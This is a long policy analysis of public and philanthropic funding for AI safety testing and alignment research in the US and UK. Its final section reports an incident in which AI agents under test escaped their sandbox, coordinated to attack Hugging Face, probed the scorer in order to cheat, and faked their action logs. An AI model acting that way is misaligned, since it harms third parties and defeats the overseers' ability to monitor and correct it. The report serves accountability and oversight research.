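NIST expected to publish eight evaluations of advanced models in 2027 with the funding increase and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public would probably see only a small part of its work even with the extra money.

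Congress had not settled the center's funding when the fiscal year began. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million excluding local projects, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is close to the administration's total, so NIST could fund the center's increase only by cutting other research. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee expresses support for research at NIST in AI, quantum science and other fields. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

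Even with more money, the center may struggle to hire. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract them for temporary "tours of duty" in government, which he said would take resources. Most of the proposed scientific posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year.

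Tours of duty would bring in people who know how companies build models, but a tester who hopes to return to an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. Donor-funded groups don't have to follow federal pay scales, so they can compete with the center for the same small pool of testers. More donations could make the government's hiring problem worse, at least until more people learn to do the work.

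The center has still hired some very good people. Transformer reported in July that the center's staff included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, and that many people considered its technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

### Changes of director and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason for his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to AP.

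Burns's removal may have hurt recruitment more than the salaries do. Many people who know how to test advanced models learned at AI companies, and they now have reason to worry that they could lose a government job because of where they used to work.

In the spring, the administration asked Congress for $5 million to fund research and published evaluations of advanced models. In June, it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had done so, and AP reported in November that publication had not resumed. The public saw DualChem's results in October because Scale released them.

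Two people told Transformer that the center was still testing models in July. Officials and developers may have learned a good deal from these tests, but nothing about them was published, so outside researchers couldn't check the methods and potential buyers couldn't use the results.

The companies' system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities but list none found by the American center. The center may have found less, its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have left them out, and the halt in publication makes it very hard to tell which.

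### Closer to the White House

The center has also moved closer to the president. In October 2026 The Information reported, according to CNA, that the administration planned to bring three of the center's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. In November two former officials told AP that the White House arrangement was informal. All of this comes from unnamed sources, but their accounts are consistent.

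The center had little influence within the Commerce Department. In 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the center as peripheral to these decisions. Fall received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but people with better access to the president apparently had more influence. Testers who work beside those people might at least be heard. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

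Some people also hope that a more prominent center would get more money. Prominence seems less likely to affect funding, because the administration had already asked for a large increase and Congress controls the budget. Kratsios's support could still help, since he could lobby for people who report to him.

Critics told AP that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, and that officials could alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. AP doesn't report a case of either. Outsiders would struggle to notice such interference while the center published nothing.

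Keeping the center inside the Commerce Department didn't protect it. The administration removed Burns and stopped publication months before the reported plan to move officials. As of July, no law defined the center's duties, so the administration could change them without asking Congress. Britain's institute is also close to the head of government, yet it still publishes results that AI companies may dislike. This suggests that a testing body in that position can be open about its work, at least if its government allows it.

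Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, has broader worries about secrecy. He told AP that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter, and that this draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force fits that concern. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff.

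### What the government leaves thin

The American center fits the common description better than the British institute does. It mainly works on testing, national security and standards, and does much less of the alignment research usually associated with donors. But the description leaves out how little the government spends. Coefficient Giving's recent recommendation for Redwood Research alone comes to more than $35 million a year, over three times what Congress gives the center.

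Some of the center's budget isn't for safety. NIST justified its 2027 request partly by promising wider adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. The center's place within NIST encourages this, since House Science Committee (2026) gives NIST's mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". The $10 million is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the government spends on preventing AI disasters, apart from the loan and the help from other agencies.

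The clearest shortage is of published results. Donors can partly make up for it by paying nonprofits to test released models and publish the results, though that leaves out unreleased models and classified tests. Donors can also fund work on harms outside national security, such as discrimination, which the center's testing agreements barely cover.

Tests for agents are another gap that donors could help fill without special access. A nonprofit can develop a way to check an agent's actions step by step, publish it, and send it to NIST when the agency asks for comments. NIST would still be better placed to promote a shared method, because companies are more likely to accept one from an agency they already work with than from a group that campaigns against them.

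There are also few checks on whether companies keep their own promises. In September 2026 leading AI companies agreed with Trump to use independent auditors, but AP reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the agreement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would play if companies could set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The center could check the auditors' work, but it would need more staff and permission to publish any disagreement.

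## A government fund for alignment research and the team that left it

The UK government, like private donors, supports alignment research. Its AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund, the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen 60 projects. A few months later the institute's chief scientist and several of its alignment researchers left to start a nonprofit, Resolution, with up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The researchers who left don't claim that alignment research can't thrive inside government.

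### Who contributes what

The fund's original backers included the UK and Canadian institutes, the research organization CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also took part. The total rose by £12 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy joined, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Coefficient Giving isn't listed among the backers.

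Some backers offer support other than grants. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private investors can buy stakes in companies that turn alignment research into products. The UK institute's scientists advise the grantees, which may help a mathematician who has never worked on AI more than money would.

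| Contributor | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Up to $1 million through CIFAR, for Canadian research only |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Help with administering OpenAI's grant; any money of its own is unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Management, selection and expert advice; share of the money unknown |
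| Other backers | Amounts unknown |

CIFAR explained when the fund opened that the Canadian contribution is restricted, so some of the pooled money can go only to certain projects.

The published figures don't show how much of the fund's money is public and how much is private. OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. The total private share is probably a good deal larger, since Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences presumably contributed too. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. The founders of Resolution, some of whom ran the fund, later called it a £30 million project, which may be a round number or may include some of the computing.

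In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute advertised more than £15 million in grant funding on its website. This figure may not be the government's share of the fund, because the fund's launch total was also just over £15 million and included money from private backers. The institute also runs other grant programs, so the figure could cover several of them.

### How the fund chose its projects

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 500 words, describing a problem and their approach to it. The institute received more than 800 of these from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.

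Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor", according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the finished proposals, and the guidance required the final panel to be independent of the sponsors. That rule matters because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

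The fund accepted 60 projects, about three in five of those shortlisted but fewer than one in thirteen of all applications. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average was £450,000 per project. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The terms were stricter than those of a typical gift. The institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Unlike a university, a new nonprofit with little in the bank may struggle to cover salaries while it waits. Organizations engaged in economic activity also had to check whether a £315,000 threshold under British subsidy rules applied to them.

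The schedule was another difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for the fund's projects in general. This suggests that the institute paid for some projects from its own budget while partners paid for others. Four months is short for research that depends on hiring someone. At a webinar in August 2025, one applicant complained that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit researchers. The institute had planned to make decisions that November but didn't announce the grants until February.

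### What influence the contributors have

AI companies are paying for research into the dangers of their own products, so it matters whether they can steer the grants. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money didn't influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. This is fairly believable because OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, four months after the deadline for full proposals.

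Earlier contributors had more opportunity to influence which projects were funded. The guidance allowed every funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Applicants also had to give the partners information for background checks, and the partners could remove an application if the information didn't satisfy them. Anthropic, a backer from the start, could therefore have given a low score to a project it disliked. There is no sign that it did, but the scores aren't public.

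OpenAI argued that a company might want to fund work it doesn't control because outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It said these ideas would become especially valuable if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems. This is a sensible reason, though the grant also lets OpenAI point to its support for independent research when critics ask about safety.

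Some of the fund's advisers may have conflicts of interest. They include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research; Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind; and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. Bengio may have had no part in that decision, since the advisory board and the selection panel are different bodies. The people best able to judge alignment proposals often work for organizations that might apply, so a public fund should explain how it handles such cases.

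### What the money pays for

LawZero is using its grant to develop Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping it won't develop goals of its own. The system also tracks the source of its information and how trustworthy that source is, so that it can tell fact from opinion.

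Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying two branches of economics to AI. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result, and information design is the study of who should learn what. The economists are modeling how an AI system adapts to its users over time and what it should remember, since a developer can deliberately make an AI forget something, which an employer can't do to an employee.

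Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. A standard optimizer can produce a very capable model, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. The project will test this optimizer at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

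These are plans, and it is too early to judge the results. They do fit the claim in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that the institute deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates. Bengio is famous enough that LawZero could probably have raised the money elsewhere. A pair of economists with no history in AI safety might never have approached a specialist donor, so funding projects like theirs adds to what donors pay for.

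### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the grants in February, it promised a second round that summer. By August, *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's website for the fund, said a similar program was unlikely in 2026. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

The institute gave no reason for the change. One obvious possible cause is that the team that ran the first round had just lost several members. The government was also breaking up the institute's parent department that summer, and the institute's planned budget for the year was slightly smaller than the previous year's. Any of these alone could have delayed a new round.

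The cancellation matters more for this fund than for most because it was meant to attract people from other fields. An economist who tries alignment research for a year needs some prospect of further funding before giving up other work. Donors can also lose interest in a program, but there are several of them, so a good researcher rejected by one can apply to another.

### Other public grants for safety research

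Besides the Alignment Project, Britain has the institute's Systemic Safety Grants, which support research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids, financial markets and employers all come to rely on AI. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports grants of up to £200,000 each. The 20 grants total about £4 million, so nearly every project must have received close to the maximum. The grant-search company Granted, which published her report, puts the whole program at £8.5 million.

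Little of this is alignment research in the strict sense. A study of how AI could destabilize a financial market is as much about the market as the model. Donors who worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI might give it low priority, but a government has good reason to be interested because it has to keep the market running.

The institute has also offered academics and nonprofits grants of £50,000 to £200,000 through a Challenge Fund, according to the UK government's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The fund covers the institute's research priorities more generally, and its largest grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

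ARIA runs a separate program called Safeguarded AI. When the Alignment Project opened, ARIA's Nora Ammann said that the two programs would complement each other and that she was particularly interested in "mathematically rigorous" assurances about advanced systems. Such an assurance would be a proof that a system stays within certain limits, which testing can't provide because it may miss cases where the system exceeds them.

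The United States combined public and private money for safety research before Britain did. In 2023 the National Science Foundation ran a safety research program that Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) helped fund. A donor that pays into an existing public program benefits from the agency's reviewers and its reach among universities but has to accept the agency's pace and rules.

Britain's largest program of this kind is small compared with the biggest private grants. Its £27 million, which includes private money, is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. Coefficient Giving offered more than four times as much to a single organization in July 2026.

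### A new organization with one donor

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. In June 2026 he and his cofounders launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came with him from the institute's alignment team. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More researchers from both groups were due to join, and Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

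Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution on July 10. The foundation describes it as its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The foundation therefore doesn't have to pay the full amount if Resolution can't find enough good people. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, so the base sum alone falls within that range.

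Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its winners. The comparison is a bit unfair to the government, which had to choose among hundreds of proposals from strangers, whereas the foundation was assessing one plan from well-known researchers.

Coefficient Giving has also changed its rules to speed up decisions, and reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project was trying to attract the same sort of people. The public and private funders had similar ideas about what the field lacked, but the private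 funder could act much faster.

A quick decision by two people is risky because fewer people can notice a mistake. Resolution also starts with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. The founders plan to find others once they have results, but until then Resolution could fail if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

The base sum includes a small budget for grants to outside alignment projects and to shared services that the field depends on, so Resolution may take over a little of what the Alignment Project did. It hasn't said how much it will give away.

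### Why the founders wanted to be large

Resolution's founders want stronger reasons to believe that an AI system will behave well once it is more capable than the people supervising it. They argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, which gives little idea of when the fixes will stop working. Resolution plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory, an area where Irving thinks the companies do almost nothing.

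Irving described one of the problems to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge. While Irving worked at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes tested the idea with people. Two debaters argued over the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a flaw somewhere, which isn't very persuasive.

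Irving says nobody has a good solution to this, and it could affect any method that uses AI systems to help supervise AI systems. Resolution is pursuing several lines of research at once because its founders don't expect any single one to succeed. They argue that progress in one area can fill a gap in another, and that this happens faster when researchers talk every day than when separate groups exchange ideas every six months. The institute's alignment team and Timaeus had already worked together, and the founders cite that experience as a main reason for joining forces.

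They also plan to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the research, which is why they need far more money than a group of theorists usually does. Theory suits this approach because a computer can check a proof, whereas it is harder to tell whether an experiment on today's models reveals anything about future ones. The founders admit that automation may not work in time.

Security is another cost that a large organization can spread across many projects, while a dozen small groups would each have to pay for their own. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with a nonprofit that can't protect them from theft. In some cases a company may not be free to decide alone who gets access.

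### Whether government was the problem

In the founding post's section on independence, the founders say they considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might need to publicize bad news. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they write, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also worried that urgent work on current products would gradually crowd out their more theoretical research, but they don't raise either concern about the institute.

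The security argument is a reason to stay in government. The institute already has access to unreleased models, and companies have some confidence that it can protect them. Irving's team gave up that access and confidence when it left, and will have to earn both again.

The size of the Resolution grant is a better reason to leave, though the founders don't present it as one. The grant is worth about £119 million, almost twice the institute's budget for 2025/26, so the institute could hardly have offered that much to one of its teams. In October 2026 the government promised the whole institute an extra £120 million, almost exactly the size of the grant. The government can therefore find such sums, but this money had to pay for other teams too, and the promise came months after Irving left.

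Irving attributes his own move to family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*, and he told 80,000 Hours that returning to the United States was better for his partner. London and the San Francisco Bay Area are the two places where he can do his work. He calls the institute his favorite job to date, has agreed to keep advising it, and urges experienced researchers to apply for his old position.

His reasons don't explain why his colleagues left too. Resolution lets people work remotely from London, so a British researcher could have joined without moving, but would have had no family reason to leave. They may have wanted to keep working with Irving, or the better pay and larger computing budget may have attracted them. Resolution promises salaries well above those of nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's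 *Sub Team Lead* advertisement listed a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 for the leader of its control research team.

### What Irving could do in government

Irving's account of the institute is mostly favorable. He valued being close to national security staff and policymakers. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies.

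He found that some governments listen only to other governments. When the institute presented its own research to foreign officials alongside work by METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems, the officials listened more closely than they would have if the nonprofits had come alone. The institute thus made donor-funded research more influential in these cases without spending anything on it.

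Irving doesn't seem to have left because of bureaucracy. He says the institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, became somewhat more so as it grew, and then improved its procedures. He thinks its good results persuaded the rest of government to give it more freedom. His interviewer, Tom Reed, is a former colleague from the institute, so the setting may have been friendly, but Irving had already left and had little to gain by flattering his old employer.

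The job pulled him away from alignment. At first he spent about 80 percent of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 20 percent on alignment and 80 percent on broader questions across the institute's research teams. He enjoyed the variety, but a government that employs one of the world's leading alignment researchers will understandably want his opinion on other subjects too. An organization devoted to alignment can leave him more time to work on it.

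Hiring was another weakness. Irving says the institute attracts talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones. This may be part of why his team there concentrated on field-building, since the Alignment Project could pay an established professor who would never have become a civil servant. He describes the move to Resolution as a shift from field-building toward automation.

Leaving has also made it easier for Irving to speak freely. Reed asked him when AI development should slow down, and he answered "now", adding that the right moment had probably already passed. A serving chief scientist could perhaps have said the same in private, but saying it on a podcast would have been awkward while ministers were courting investment from AI companies.

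Irving argues that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits, because the companies already employ so many that one more adds relatively little.

### Who does the institute's alignment work now

It is unclear who replaced him. In August 2026 the institute appointed Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser on AI who had helped set it up, as director, and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) doesn't mention a new chief scientist or head of alignment.

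Some of the work has continued. An AI Security Institute job advertisement for a new team on the risks of AI agents lists alignment researchers among the team's future colleagues. Benjamin Hilton is hiring for the team, and Irving advises it. The team will look for protections beyond traditional alignment and control, especially those the British government is well placed to introduce, and will draw on national security expertise that outsiders don't have.

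One advertisement is weak evidence that the institute is changing direction, but the institute has good reason to concentrate on research that needs classified information about how a hostile state might use AI agents. Resolution can't give theorists that information, although it can now pay them more than the institute can and buy them more computing power.

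## Donor-funded evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation

Donors also pay for work that is usually described as the government's job. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. But the detailed outside study of the agents' behavior came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that rely on donations.

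### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI requested the study, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It reached an agreement with the nonprofits on July 29, eight days after publicly admitting that its agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions in the agreement: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged their behavior.

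Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all.

The extra visits changed the results a good deal. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a particular message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that had been directing many of the others.

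OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they hadn't been able to describe, and they wrote that it hadn't. OpenAI let them print only thirty extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The company also commented on the report's emphasis and tone.

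### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a "flag" obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, well before they attacked Hugging Face, although early press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

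This correction matters for preventing another attack because securing the answers better wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in. The investigators also traced much of the behavior to impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require, and agents given these tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

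Some agents learned to fake the record of their actions, so a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found this in about 7 percent of transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. Greenblatt, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. That is somewhat reassuring, but more skillful fakes would have been harder to spot.

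### What they couldn't check

The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would have behaved better with different instructions or attempted something worse.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis, though the investigators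 didn't catch it lying.

The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's plans to prevent another one. It also left out most of what happened before July 7 and everything after July 13. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, objected to these exclusions in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thought was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

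The public has to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for those matters. METR and Redwood, nonprofits that took no payment, studied the agents but didn't see the report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers, presumably for a fee, to validate its key findings.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether to call *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* independent. One argued that it couldn't be, because OpenAI had the power to cut passages and to refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when its first data proved inadequate. The critics are right about the study's scope, but their complaint is weaker against its findings, many of which are embarrassing for OpenAI. The report is also unusually open about its weaknesses.

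### Who pays Redwood and METR

METR's policy is to refuse payment from companies for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth. That is probably more than the three investigators earned in six days, so OpenAI may have covered most of the direct cost in kind, while donors paid for the staff and their organizations.

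Redwood's best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, whose grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. A press article by Stan (2026), *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, gives about half that amount. The two figures are probably compatible, since $36 million a year would come to $72 million over two years. This reading is supported by Epoch AI's records, which list a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, almost exactly a third of its three-year, $68 million renewal.

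Coefficient Giving describes the $70 million grant as money for expanding Redwood over the next two years, and cites the investigation as an example of Redwood's past work. Stan overstates the connection by presenting the grant as having paid for the investigation.

METR's donors are much more varied, and its funding statement doesn't name Coefficient Giving. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED. According to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR received about $17 million of the $38 million raised for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

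The list ends with "many others", so a donor it doesn't name may still have funded METR. Some of Dustin Moskovitz's money may also reach METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to it.

METR's funding is partly public. The UK AI Security Institute supports it, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. These arrangements fit Young's complementary relation.

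METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This costs it money, since these companies employ many of the people who care about AI safety and can afford to donate. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Other safety nonprofits have different policies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among that research group's main supporters, along with a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

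### Donors' money for measurement

Coefficient Giving's renewal for Epoch AI is more than double what it gave in the previous four years. The money will help Epoch AI roughly triple its capacity, expand its benchmarks and data, and study the economics of AI. Epoch AI's work gives governments and journalists figures that don't come from AI companies.

Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about 95 percent of the donations of known size in Epoch AI's *Funders*. The true share is a little lower because the list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for one from Schmidt Sciences. Epoch AI also does paid work for organizations it writes about, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and has advised the British government and the European AI Office. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidize these clients.

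Donors were already giving large sums for measurement in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on LessWrong, found that 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding that year went to evaluations and benchmarks, or about $19 million of the $28 million in the sample. Most of these evaluation and benchmark grants were connected to a single call for proposals on benchmarks. The author downloaded the foundation's public list of grants, selected those for risks from advanced AI, excluded policy grants and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the name of the grant alone.

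The analysis also found that other technical grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Its author worried that evaluations would show when dangerous AI systems existed without stopping anyone from building them. That could happen, but evidence that a model is dangerous can also make companies and governments more willing to pay for safeguards.

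The 68 percent figure covers only part of the foundation's giving that year. The author collected the data with two months of the year left, when the foundation hadn't yet listed every grant it had approved. The foundation later reported $168 million in commitments for 2024, six times the amount in the sample, although that total also includes security and field-building. The figure is also out of date. In 2026 the foundation's grant to Resolution for alignment research was more than twice as large as its renewal for Epoch AI.

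### How nonprofits compare with state evaluators

Donor-funded evaluators can get much of the access that governments get. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Like the British institute, METR depends on the companies' consent for this access.

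METR wants outsiders to have a larger role after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that companies log misbehavior by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead or at least review these investigations, which would examine how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded that question.

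Most of the secrets in this investigation belonged to OpenAI, so a government evaluator would have lacked much of the advantage it has when information is classified. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect. AI companies could make similar arrangements, or a law could require them to. Without such a law, the British and American testing bodies would have had to negotiate with OpenAI much as METR did.

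The nonprofits began work on the evening of the day they reached their agreement and published a 91-page report four weeks later. A small organization with flexible funding can drop its other projects for an emergency more easily than an agency that has a fixed budget and answers to a minister. With more time, however, the investigators could have checked more of the AI's analysis by hand.

The donor-funded evaluators were also free to publish, while the American center was not, because the administration had halted its publications in June. But OpenAI could make cuts to the Hugging Face report, and the companies in METR's May study could approve which non-public evidence it used. A company's veto is narrower than a government's ban on publication because it covers only what the company itself disclosed, though that material is often the most interesting part.

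METR acknowledges in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. Donations can't remove this dependence, because a nonprofit that never takes a company's money still needs the company to invite it back. A state tester without legal powers also depends on being invited.

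### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Donors may have their own reasons to care how well AI companies do. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

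If those valuations collapsed, evaluators could lose funding just after they had hired more people. Coefficient Giving wants organizations to grow now so that they can use new money well when it arrives. Two- or three-year grants would protect Redwood and Epoch AI for a while.

A longer grant wouldn't help with conflicts of interest. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money when an evaluator reports that the company's models are dangerous. Even if the donor never interferes with the report, the evaluator may avoid a subject that it expects to annoy its main funder.

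Epoch AI argues for accepting some of this exposure. It invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, and says that any gains give it more to spend when its work matters most. The same reasoning applies to donors, who become richer if AI advances quickly, just as the need for scrutiny grows. This is a decent answer to the worry about timing, but Epoch AI's investments worsen the conflict of interest because it publishes data about an industry whose shares it owns.

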